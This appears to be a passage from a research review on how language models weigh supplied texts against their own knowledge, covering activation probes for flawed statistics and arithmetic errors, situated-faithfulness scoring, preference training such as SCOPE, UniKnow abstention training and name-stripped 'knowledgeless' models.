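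Ping and colleagues also placed the verified answer in the prompt in half of the trials. This lowered the failure rate from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came in the opening question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when it came as a challenge. In that 6.3% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer that it had already given and that was in its prompt. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* reports that models similarly gave up correct answers to medical questions after misleading context was added.

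### Probes for valid methods and valid numbers

These experiments do not show whether a model that follows a bad text failed to recognize it or recognized it but did not act on that. To investigate, Pradhan and Goley examined the activations of two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. They used a simple probe that takes the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts as a direction, then scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

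One probe compared suitable methods with unsuitable jargon, and another compared valid statistics with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one scenario, such as customer retention, and tested it on another. A probe that had merely learned the wording of one scenario should fail this test. The average scores were:

| What the probe separates | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
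| Suitable and unsuitable methods, in the conversation | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in a claim on its own | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the conversation | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The probe for methods worked across scenarios and held up in several checks for superficial explanations. The descriptions of unsuitable methods shared few words between scenarios, and removing differences in the density of technical terms left scores of 0.93 and 0.89. Pradhan and Goley removed differences in length only in OLMo, where this reduced the score to 0.79.

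The 0.87 and 0.88 for statistics are averages of adjusted AUROCs. Whenever a probe ranked the texts in the wrong order, Pradhan and Goley subtracted its score from 1. The probes trained on disease prevalence scored 0.00 on the other two scenarios, meaning they gave every valid claim a higher impossibility score than every impossible claim, but these results count as 1.00 in the averages. Without the adjustment, the averages would be about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo.

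A score of 0.00 shows that the activations differ between the two groups. But the direction of the difference reverses between scenarios, so it can't be a general signal that a statistic is impossible. It may reflect the size or precision of the number, because the impossible values in the retention and advertising scenarios are unusually small or precise, while the one in the disease scenario is unusually large.

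The claim that the signal is "suppressed to chance" in conversation is also too strong. When Pradhan and Goley trained and tested a probe within the retention scenario, it reached 0.995 in OLMo, even with all four sources present. The information was still present, and only the transfer to other scenarios failed. But the prompts in a scenario are nearly identical apart from the statistics, so the probe may have learned to recognize particular numbers. Its high score therefore isn't strong evidence that OLMo had judged the interval.

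### Whether the wording drives the estimate

Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, mostly with Qwen 32B, to find out which parts of a prompt influence the answer. They added random noise to the tokens that described the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned.

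The restored tokens had a large effect when the analyst was the only dissenter and almost no effect when most sources agreed with the analyst. The results were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. A second analysis measured how much each component of the model pushed the answer toward the analyst's. The components pushed more strongly when the analyst used a suitable method than when the analyst used unsuitable jargon, but this push remained when the statistics became impossible.

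This is better evidence of use than a probe provides, because it changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on the answer. But noise damages all the information a token carries, not just the direction that the probe for methods had found, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model relies on that direction. The tracing also skipped the model's written reasoning and covered only the first digit of its estimate.

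Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn to judge methods but not numbers because of the published text they train on. Analytical language in that text is a fairly good sign of quality, but the statistics are almost always consistent, so models get little practice in doubting them. Their results for OLMo fit this explanation. Over four stages of its later training, the SPI gap between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

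### Wrong steps in arithmetic

An error in arithmetic is easier to define than an implausible statistic, and a model can check it without outside knowledge. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 problems of two to four steps, with each step in a separate turn of a conversation. They then replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies with a wrong one, using five kinds of error, such as adding one to the result, multiplying it by ten, or giving hours instead of minutes. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B), and ran Qwen3-4B both with and without its reasoning mode.

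Probes separated conversations with an error from those without one almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997. The models' output gave little sign of a problem. The best uncertainty measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. In ordinary mode, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave one of the two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. The paper gives no figures for this last result, so it is hard to assess.

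They also tested whether the probe could predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues call the contrast "knowing but not saying".

The probe's failure to predict wrong answers is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe flagged 96% to 100% of the conversations that contained an error, so its scores had little room to vary with whether the answer was wrong.

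The comparison group was also unusual. A failure was a problem that a model solved without the planted error but not with it. The formula puts all other conversations with an error in the comparison group, including those in which the model would have been wrong anyway. There must have been many of these, because the models in ordinary mode solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without a planted error. The error lowered their accuracy by only a few points, so there were probably few failures and the estimates were probably imprecise.

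### Whether the probe found an error or unusual numbers

Goel and colleagues ran two checks on the probe. They first tested it only on problems that had not appeared in its training data in any version, and its score changed by at most 0.003. They then trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. It scored above 0.91 for every model and every kind of error, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for results that were wrong by exactly one. The scores on these off-by-one results are the strongest evidence that the probe had learned something general, because such results look ordinary.

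Another result suggests a simpler explanation for much of its success. Before a model does any computation, it converts each token to a fixed list of numbers. Goel and colleagues found that a probe trained on the average of these lists already scored about 0.91. The average roughly records which tokens appear in the prompt, but not their order or how they relate to one another. Much of the difference between correct and incorrect conversations was therefore in which numbers they contained. The problems use values from fixed sets, so correct results may tend to be rounder than incorrect ones, which have one added.

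Goel and colleagues argue that the signal comes from computation because a probe on the last token alone scored exactly 0.5 before the first layer and about 0.4 higher after it. But the last token of a prompt is normally the same in every conversation, so it can't carry information about the conversation until the first layer lets it draw on the other tokens. The score would jump whether the model was checking the arithmetic or just passing on which numbers it had seen. Testing the token averages on the held-out kinds of error would help to distinguish these explanations.

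Turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode left the probe's score almost unchanged but reduced accuracy after an error from 27.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy on problems without errors also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model worse at acting on errors it has detected. The replies after an error averaged about 90 tokens, which is short for written reasoning, so many may have stopped before reaching an answer.

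### Why readable information may not be knowledge

A calculation such as 12 × 4 = 49 contains everything needed to find the mistake. A model's activations represent the prompt, so they also contain this information in some form, even if the model never checks the result. A complex classifier reading the activations could therefore do the multiplication itself. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, which should work only if the model has already made the information accessible. However, the score of 0.91 from the token averages shows that even a simple probe can succeed without any such work by the model.

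A stricter test is whether the information affects what the model does. One of Goel and colleagues' methods comes close to testing this. When the probe raised an alarm, they deleted the earlier reply and had the model write a new one. The probe then raised an alarm in only 32% to 39% of cases, but accuracy didn't rise to match. With Qwen2.5-3B, the new replies corrected 21 of 65 final answers and made 16 others wrong. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal did not necessarily cause the wrong answers, and they claim only that the information can be read from the activations.

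Even this doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, because the experiment changed the text and not the activations. The new reply may also have contained a mistake, which is likely for a model that fails most of these problems. A direct test would change the signal while keeping the text the same, as Du and Hu did with their signal for impossible problems.

The two studies of probes tested different things when they examined whether a model still registers a flaw that is part of a longer prompt. Pradhan and Goley report scores near chance, while Goel and colleagues report scores above 0.98. Pradhan and Goley's low scores come from applying a probe to a new subject with a new kind of flaw. The problems in Goel and colleagues' paper, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, all come from the same 12 templates, and even the held-out errors are wrong results in the same kind of calculation. The closest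 match in Pradhan and Goley's study is the probe used only within the retention scenario, which scored just as high, at 0.995. Both results are consistent with a model whose activations register that particular numbers are odd but carry no general signal that a text is unreliable.

### How to test whether the two judgements are separate

None of these probes measured self-knowledge and judgement of the text in the same model at the same time. To show that the two are separate, researchers would need to find a signal for each that varies independently of the other. The self-knowledge signal should depend on whether the model can answer the question without the passage, so it should stay the same when a true passage is swapped for a false one. The signal for judging the text should change with the passage, even on questions the model can't answer without it.

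Those questions are essential because of knowledge conflict. If a model knows that Tami Lynn sang the song, a probe could identify the altered passage just by detecting that it disagrees with the model's memory. Such a probe would look like a detector of false text, but would stop working as soon as the memory was wrong or missing. These cases tell the two apart:

| The model's memory | The passage | Does a conflict signal appear? | Should a signal for false text appear? |
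|---|---|---|---|
| Tami Lynn | Names Tami Lynn | No | No |
| Tami Lynn | Names Anne Archer | Yes | Yes |
| Another wrong singer | Names Tami Lynn | Yes | No |
| Anne Archer | Names Anne Archer | No | Yes |
| None | Names Anne Archer | No | Yes |

An experiment that uses only questions the model can answer covers just the first two rows, where the last two columns are the same. The fourth and fifth rows can test the model only if the passage comes with some other sign that it is false, such as an internal contradiction.

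Researchers would also need to know whether the signal tracks what is true or what the text says is true. After reading the altered passage, a model could represent "Anne Archer sang the song" as the passage's claim, as a fact, or as both. To distinguish these, researchers could ask the same model what the passage says and who really sang the song, then check whether a probe trained on one question also works on the other.

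Even independent signals might not have separate effects, so the second part of the test is to change each one and observe the model's answers. Instead of making two judgements, the model might use a single signal for how plausible an answer seems, whether it recalled the answer or read it. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is much like such a signal. If there were only one signal, strengthening it would make the model answer more questions from memory and accept more passages.

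If the model has two separate signals, a researcher could change the effect of one without changing the effect of the other. But a model that becomes surer of its memory should also reject more passages that contradict that memory, even if it judges passages as before. To avoid this, the researcher could test self-knowledge with questions that come without a passage, and test judgement of the text with passages about invented people. Strengthening the signal for unreliable text should then make the model reject more of the passages without making it decline more of the questions. Comparing this with random changes of the same size would show whether the effect was specific to that signal.

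Ferrando and colleagues carried out part of such a test. When they amplified a feature for unknown names in Gemma models, the models declined more questions. The questions came without passages, so the effect on judgement of a text is unknown. Researchers could amplify the same feature while the model reads true and altered passages about invented people. If the model then accepted both kinds as often as before, the feature would affect self-knowledge but not judgement of the text.

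## Prompts, checks and training meant to make trust selective

Developers can try to improve how a model uses texts without knowing whether its judgements of a text's reliability and of its own knowledge are separate internally. A remedy works if the model accepts fewer false texts and still accepts the true ones. Three remedies each failed at least part of this test: comparing texts with the model's closed-book answers, telling the model to verify its sources, and using a probe to choose which questions to challenge. Other remedies explicitly use the model's confidence in its own answer, or change what it learns in training.

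### Scoring a model on true and false texts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, define situated faithfulness as a model's ability to answer correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong. They ask each question twice, once with a true text and once with a false one, and compute:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true texts + accuracy with false texts) / 2

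The highest possible score depends on what the model can recall. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no text could get all 100 right with true texts, because it can read the answers it doesn't know. It could get at most 60 right with false texts, because they can't supply the answers it lacks. Its best possible score is therefore (100% + 60%) / 2, or 80%.

The limit isn't absolute. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% correctly with no text and 25.3% correctly when given false texts and a warning, perhaps because a text with one wrong detail can still contain useful clues.

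Under this scoring, success on false texts depends on self-knowledge. Suppose a model rejects the altered passage about Tami Lynn but can't recall the singer. If it says "I don't know", it earns no more than if it had named Anne Archer. To score, it must have the right answer in memory and recognize that this answer is more reliable than the passage. A model that could detect every false text but remembered nothing would score 50%.

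Half of the texts in the test are false, which is far more than most searches would return. GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with no text, but only 53.9% with an ordinary prompt that told it to use the text. If only 10% of the texts were false, the ordinary prompt would give about 85% correct answers, well above what the model scored from memory.

GPT-4o produced most of the false texts by rewriting true ones so that they led to wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also collected Reddit posts in which people had made factual mistakes. The posts misled the models just as badly. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the matching multiple-choice questions was 12.5% when it was given the posts, compared with 84.1% when it had no text. GPT-4o had helped to find the posts by flagging doubtful claims, so the set favours mistakes that this model can notice.

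### Letting the model choose, or applying a rule

Huang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing between the model's memory and the text. Three of them show the main differences:

- Warned answer: the prompt warns that the text may be wrong and tells the model to use its own judgement. The question comes before the text, because pilot tests suggested that this order makes models rely more on memory. The model gives only its final answer.
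- Written comparison: the model first answers the question from memory and again from the text. It then writes down how sure it is of the remembered answer and why, checks the text against the facts it has recalled, and picks one of the two answers.
- Confidence rule: the model again produces both answers, but a fixed rule chooses. If the probability of the remembered answer is above a threshold such as 0.5, the system keeps it. Otherwise it takes the answer from the text.

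The first two are forms of what the study calls self-guided confidence reasoning, and the third is a form of rule-based confidence reasoning. The next table averages the results over the six sets of questions. Its last row is a training method for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | GPT-4o mini, true texts | GPT-4o mini, false texts | Llama-3-8B, true texts | Llama-3-8B, false texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
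| Ordinary prompt | 93% | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| Warned answer | 92% | 46% | 86% | 25% |
| Written comparison | 87% | 52% | 80% | 27% |
| Confidence rule | 81% | 52% | 74% | 43% |
| Training on reasoning | not tested | not tested | 82% | 42% |

The self-guided methods suited the stronger models. For GPT-4o, they raised situated faithfulness by up to 24.2 points over the ordinary prompt, to about 78%, against a ceiling of 85.4%. The best rule reached 74.3%. For Llama-3-8B, the confidence rule scored 58.7%, higher than the two self-guided methods at 55.7% and 53.5%. All three models date from 2024, so the line between strong and weak models has probably moved since.

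Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability. In one example, Llama-3-8B was given a false text in which Richard Daley was mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. The model correctly wrote that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years. It then wrote that it had no information about him as mayor of any other city, and answered "Philadelphia". A rule avoids this kind of mistake because it measures the model's confidence before the model sees the text, so the text can't affect the measurement.

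GPT-4o mini's results with the warned answer come closest to selective distrust. Its accuracy fell by less than 2 points with true texts and rose by 36 with false ones, so the warning would raise overall accuracy if more than about 5% of the texts were false. The confidence rule lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 18 points with true texts and raised it by 33 with false ones, so it would help overall only if more than a third of the texts were false.

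How well these rules work also depends heavily on which answer's probability they use. GPT-4o mini scored 66.9% when the rule used the probability of the remembered answer, but 53.2% when it used the probability of the answer from the text. This fits the earlier evidence that a text makes a model more likely to produce the answer it contains, whether or not that answer is true.

Better calibration doesn't always make a rule better. Huang and colleagues describe a model that answers half of a set of questions correctly and assigns 50% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. When they recalibrated Llama-3-8B's confidence, its average score rose from 58.7% to 60.8%, but its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.8% to 71.7%.

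### Training a model on its own reasoning

To improve the written comparison for Llama-3-8B, Huang and colleagues trained the model to prefer good reasoning about its confidence to bad reasoning. They produced the examples with Llama-3-8B itself, in two ways:

1. If the remembered answer was wrong, they supplied a true text and had the model explain why the text was right. They then told the model, falsely, that its memory was right and had it argue for that instead. The first explanation became the preferred one and the second the rejected one.
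2. If the remembered answer was right, they did the same with the roles reversed, so that the preferred explanation defended the memory.

They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that works from pairs of responses. For each pair, it computes how much training has raised the log-probability of each response compared with the original model:

margin = β × (rise for the preferred response − rise for the rejected response)

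loss = −log σ(margin)

The constant β scales the margin, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Training raised situated faithfulness from 53.5%, the score for the untrained written comparison, to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 82% with true texts and from 27% to 42% with false ones. Situated faithfulness rose by 10.4 points on the four sets of questions that the training drew on and by 5.9 points on the other two.

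Compared with the ordinary prompt, however, the trained model was less accurate with true texts on all six sets of questions, losing about 9 points on average. It gained 32 points with false texts, so the training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the texts were false.

One of the study's smaller experiments shows that this skill depends closely on self-knowledge. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA alone, using either its own explanations or GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, but training on its explanations gave a lower average score (55.3% against 57.0%). The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning draws on facts that Llama-3-8B doesn't know, so imitating it teaches the smaller model to claim knowledge it lacks.

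### What happens when training includes only misleading texts

A simpler idea is to collect cases in which a text misled the model and train it to give the right answer instead. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, show how this can go wrong. (The first author is a different Sun from the one behind *Divide-Then-Align*.)

The MIST test contains 1,000 questions in areas such as mathematics, science, common sense and workplace policy. Each question appears with no added text, with a misleading text that favours a plausible wrong answer, with a matching text that favours the right answer, and with a text that gives no help. The main measure, SC2W, covers only the questions that a model answers correctly with no added text. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong when the misleading text is added.

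Even strong models of 2026 made such errors. SC2W was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The form of the misleading text seems to matter a lot. GPT-5.5 lost 25.5% of its correct answers when the wrong answer came in a retrieved document, 2.6% when it came in a forum reply, and none when it came as a user's opinion. The questions also differed between these groups, so the gaps may not be due to the source alone.

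To train a model, Sun and colleagues look for questions that it answers correctly alone but gets wrong after a misleading text. The preferred response is normally the model's own correct solution, and the rejected one is the solution in which it followed the text. Their method, called SCOPE, pairs these two responses with all four versions of the prompt in equal numbers and applies DPO. For comparison, they also trained on the misleading version alone, and tested a prompt that warned the model about unreliable text. The figures are percentages:

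| Model and method | Right with no text | Right with misleading text | Right with correct text | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading texts only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 21.6 |
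| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading texts only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

Training on misleading texts alone reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with correct texts from 78.5% to 56.4%. A model that ignored every text would have scored about 70.9%, its accuracy with no text. The trained model scored well below that, so it had probably learned to avoid whatever answer a text suggests, which is worse than the broad distrust of context that Sun and colleagues describe. A test with only misleading texts would not have revealed this problem and would have ranked the method slightly above SCOPE.

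SCOPE made trust more selective in both models, since accuracy with misleading texts rose and accuracy with correct texts held steady. It reduced SC2W by roughly half for Qwen3-4B and by about a third for Llama-3.2-3B, although Sun and colleagues say that it roughly halves SC2W.

SCOPE's advantage over a warning is small. The warning alone achieved about nine-tenths of SCOPE's reduction in SC2W on both models, though scores with correct texts fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. In other experiments, warnings did much less or made models distrust good and bad texts alike. The type of question may explain the difference. Every answer in MIST had to be verifiable from the question itself, and the warning told the model to solve the problem independently if the text conflicted with it, which helps with a sum but not with the name of an obscure singer.

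The same limit applies to SCOPE's training. Its preferred response is usually one that the model produced without any text, so a model could satisfy all four kinds of training pair by solving the problem and ignoring the text. The pairs with correct texts keep the model from learning to avoid the suggested answer, but they don't train it to learn anything new from a text. Correct texts did still help the trained models. They raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 8.0 points after training, compared with 9.0 before.

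Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 questions from each of three outside tests. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 80.7% to 90.7% on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. But only one of the tests contained false claims, which were mistaken beliefs stated by users. On that test, the share of replies that followed the user stayed at 18.0% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 14.3% to 14.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. There is therefore little evidence outside SCOPE's own benchmark that it helps models resist misleading claims.

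### When neither memory nor text has the answer

Situated faithfulness and MIST give no credit for abstaining. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*, include cases where abstaining is the only right response. Like *Divide-Then-Align*, they sort questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the text contains one:

| | The text has an answer | The text has no answer |
|---|---|---|
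| The model knows an answer | Follow the text if the two differ | Answer from memory |
| The model knows no answer | Follow the text | Say "unknown" |

A question counts as known if at least 7 of 10 closed-book answers are right, and as unknown if none are. The study excludes questions with 1 to 6 right answers from its four categories. For texts without an answer, it uses both random passages and passages that a search ranked highly. The highly ranked passages are more likely to mislead a model.

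Kim and colleagues trained models on 1,000 questions, half of them known and half unknown, each with four different texts. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on seven question sets. The trained models had the best average over the four categories, and improved most where neither the model's memory nor the text had an answer. However, when the text was irrelevant, they also declined more questions they could have answered from memory. Without special training, larger models were generally better at declining when they should.

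The mix of training texts made a large difference. The next table uses results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA to calculate how often the model gave the expected answer, abstained, or gave another answer:

| Training texts | Expected answer | Abstained | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| Without altered passages | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| Without misleading search results | 69% | 5% | 26% |

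When Kim and colleagues removed either kind of difficult text, the model gave about as many expected answers as before but almost stopped abstaining. To learn when to say "unknown", a model seems to need training with passages that look as if they might contain the answer, not just with obviously irrelevant ones.

None of this teaches a model to distrust a false text, because the study assumes that every supplied text is factually correct. For example, one question asks which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The film was *Mahogany*, but another language model replaced the title with *Topaz* in the supplied passage. Training rewards the answer "Topaz", even if the model being trained had already learned the correct one.

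This passage has the same kind of error as the one about Anne Archer. In Setiawan's test, a model fails if it repeats the altered name, but in UniKnow it must repeat the name to pass. A developer who trained a model with UniKnow would improve its self-knowledge and its ability to notice missing evidence, but would also make it more likely to accept false text. The altered passages stand for facts that have changed since the model was trained, and following the passage is right in those cases, but UniKnow gives the model no way to tell a changed fact from a false one.

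### Removing the model's memory

A more radical approach is to prevent the conflict by leaving the model with almost nothing to recall. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text in which a separate program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and so on with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model couldn't connect facts to a particular person. Numbers and dates stayed in the text.

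When someone asks a question, the system replaces the names in the question and the supplied text with matching placeholders. The model answers with a placeholder, and the system converts it back into a name.

Cohen and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones of the same design and size, trained on the same text with the names left in. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows accuracy in percent:

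| Test | Size of model | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 3 billion | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Natural Questions with a supplied text | 3 billion | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Natural Questions with search results | 1.7 billion | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA with search results | 1.7 billion | 52.8 | 63.4 |

The memory almost disappeared, and the models made better use of the texts. They also abstained more often when using search results (19% compared with 11% on Natural Questions). When they could choose whether to search, they searched more often and gave fewer answers that the results didn't support. Their confidence predicted whether an answer was right slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the ordinary models.

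This helps if the texts are trustworthy, such as those in a company's own archive, because a model can't override them with an outdated fact that it never learned. But the same change removes the check that every method for situated faithfulness relies on. A model that answers 3.8% of questions correctly from memory can't exceed about 52% situated faithfulness, while the ceiling for the ordinary model, which answers 40.3% correctly, would be about 70%.

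The passages about Tami Lynn show the problem most clearly. Once the system replaces the names, the original and altered passages contain the same words, with a placeholder where the singer's name was. The model has no basis for choosing between them and will return whichever name the placeholder stands for. It also loses much of the information it could have used about sources, because the names of newspapers and government agencies become placeholders too.

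A knowledgeless model could still detect an impossible date, a contradiction within a text or a disagreement between two texts. Cohen and colleagues claim that calibration improves most when evidence is incomplete or misleading. Their tests with search results include poor evidence, such as results without the right passage, but don't compare true passages with versions containing a false answer. The results are therefore evidence of better reading, and of better abstention when evidence is missing, but they don't show whether the models would be misled by false texts more often than ordinary models are.

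### Learning which sources are accurate

A model might also learn from its training text which sources to trust, without anyone labelling the sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) proposes such an effect. Meta-learning is learning that changes how a system learns later, and it is implicit when it arises without a special training method. A model would first learn that text with certain features tends to be useful, then absorb more from new text with the same features.

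This would mainly affect the model's memory. A model that learned more from accurate sources would recall information more reliably and could recognize more false claims about familiar subjects. It wouldn't necessarily give more weight to an accurate source in a prompt.

To test that second step, researchers would need to invent two publishers, one usually right and the other usually wrong. They could train a model on articles from both, along with enough other text to reveal which is which. They would then give the model a new article from each publisher about an invented person. A model that had learned to trust selectively would treat the reliable publisher's claims as likely to be true and the other's as doubtful.

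Ordinary training seems to have taught models little of this about real publishers, judging by the near-chance source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found.
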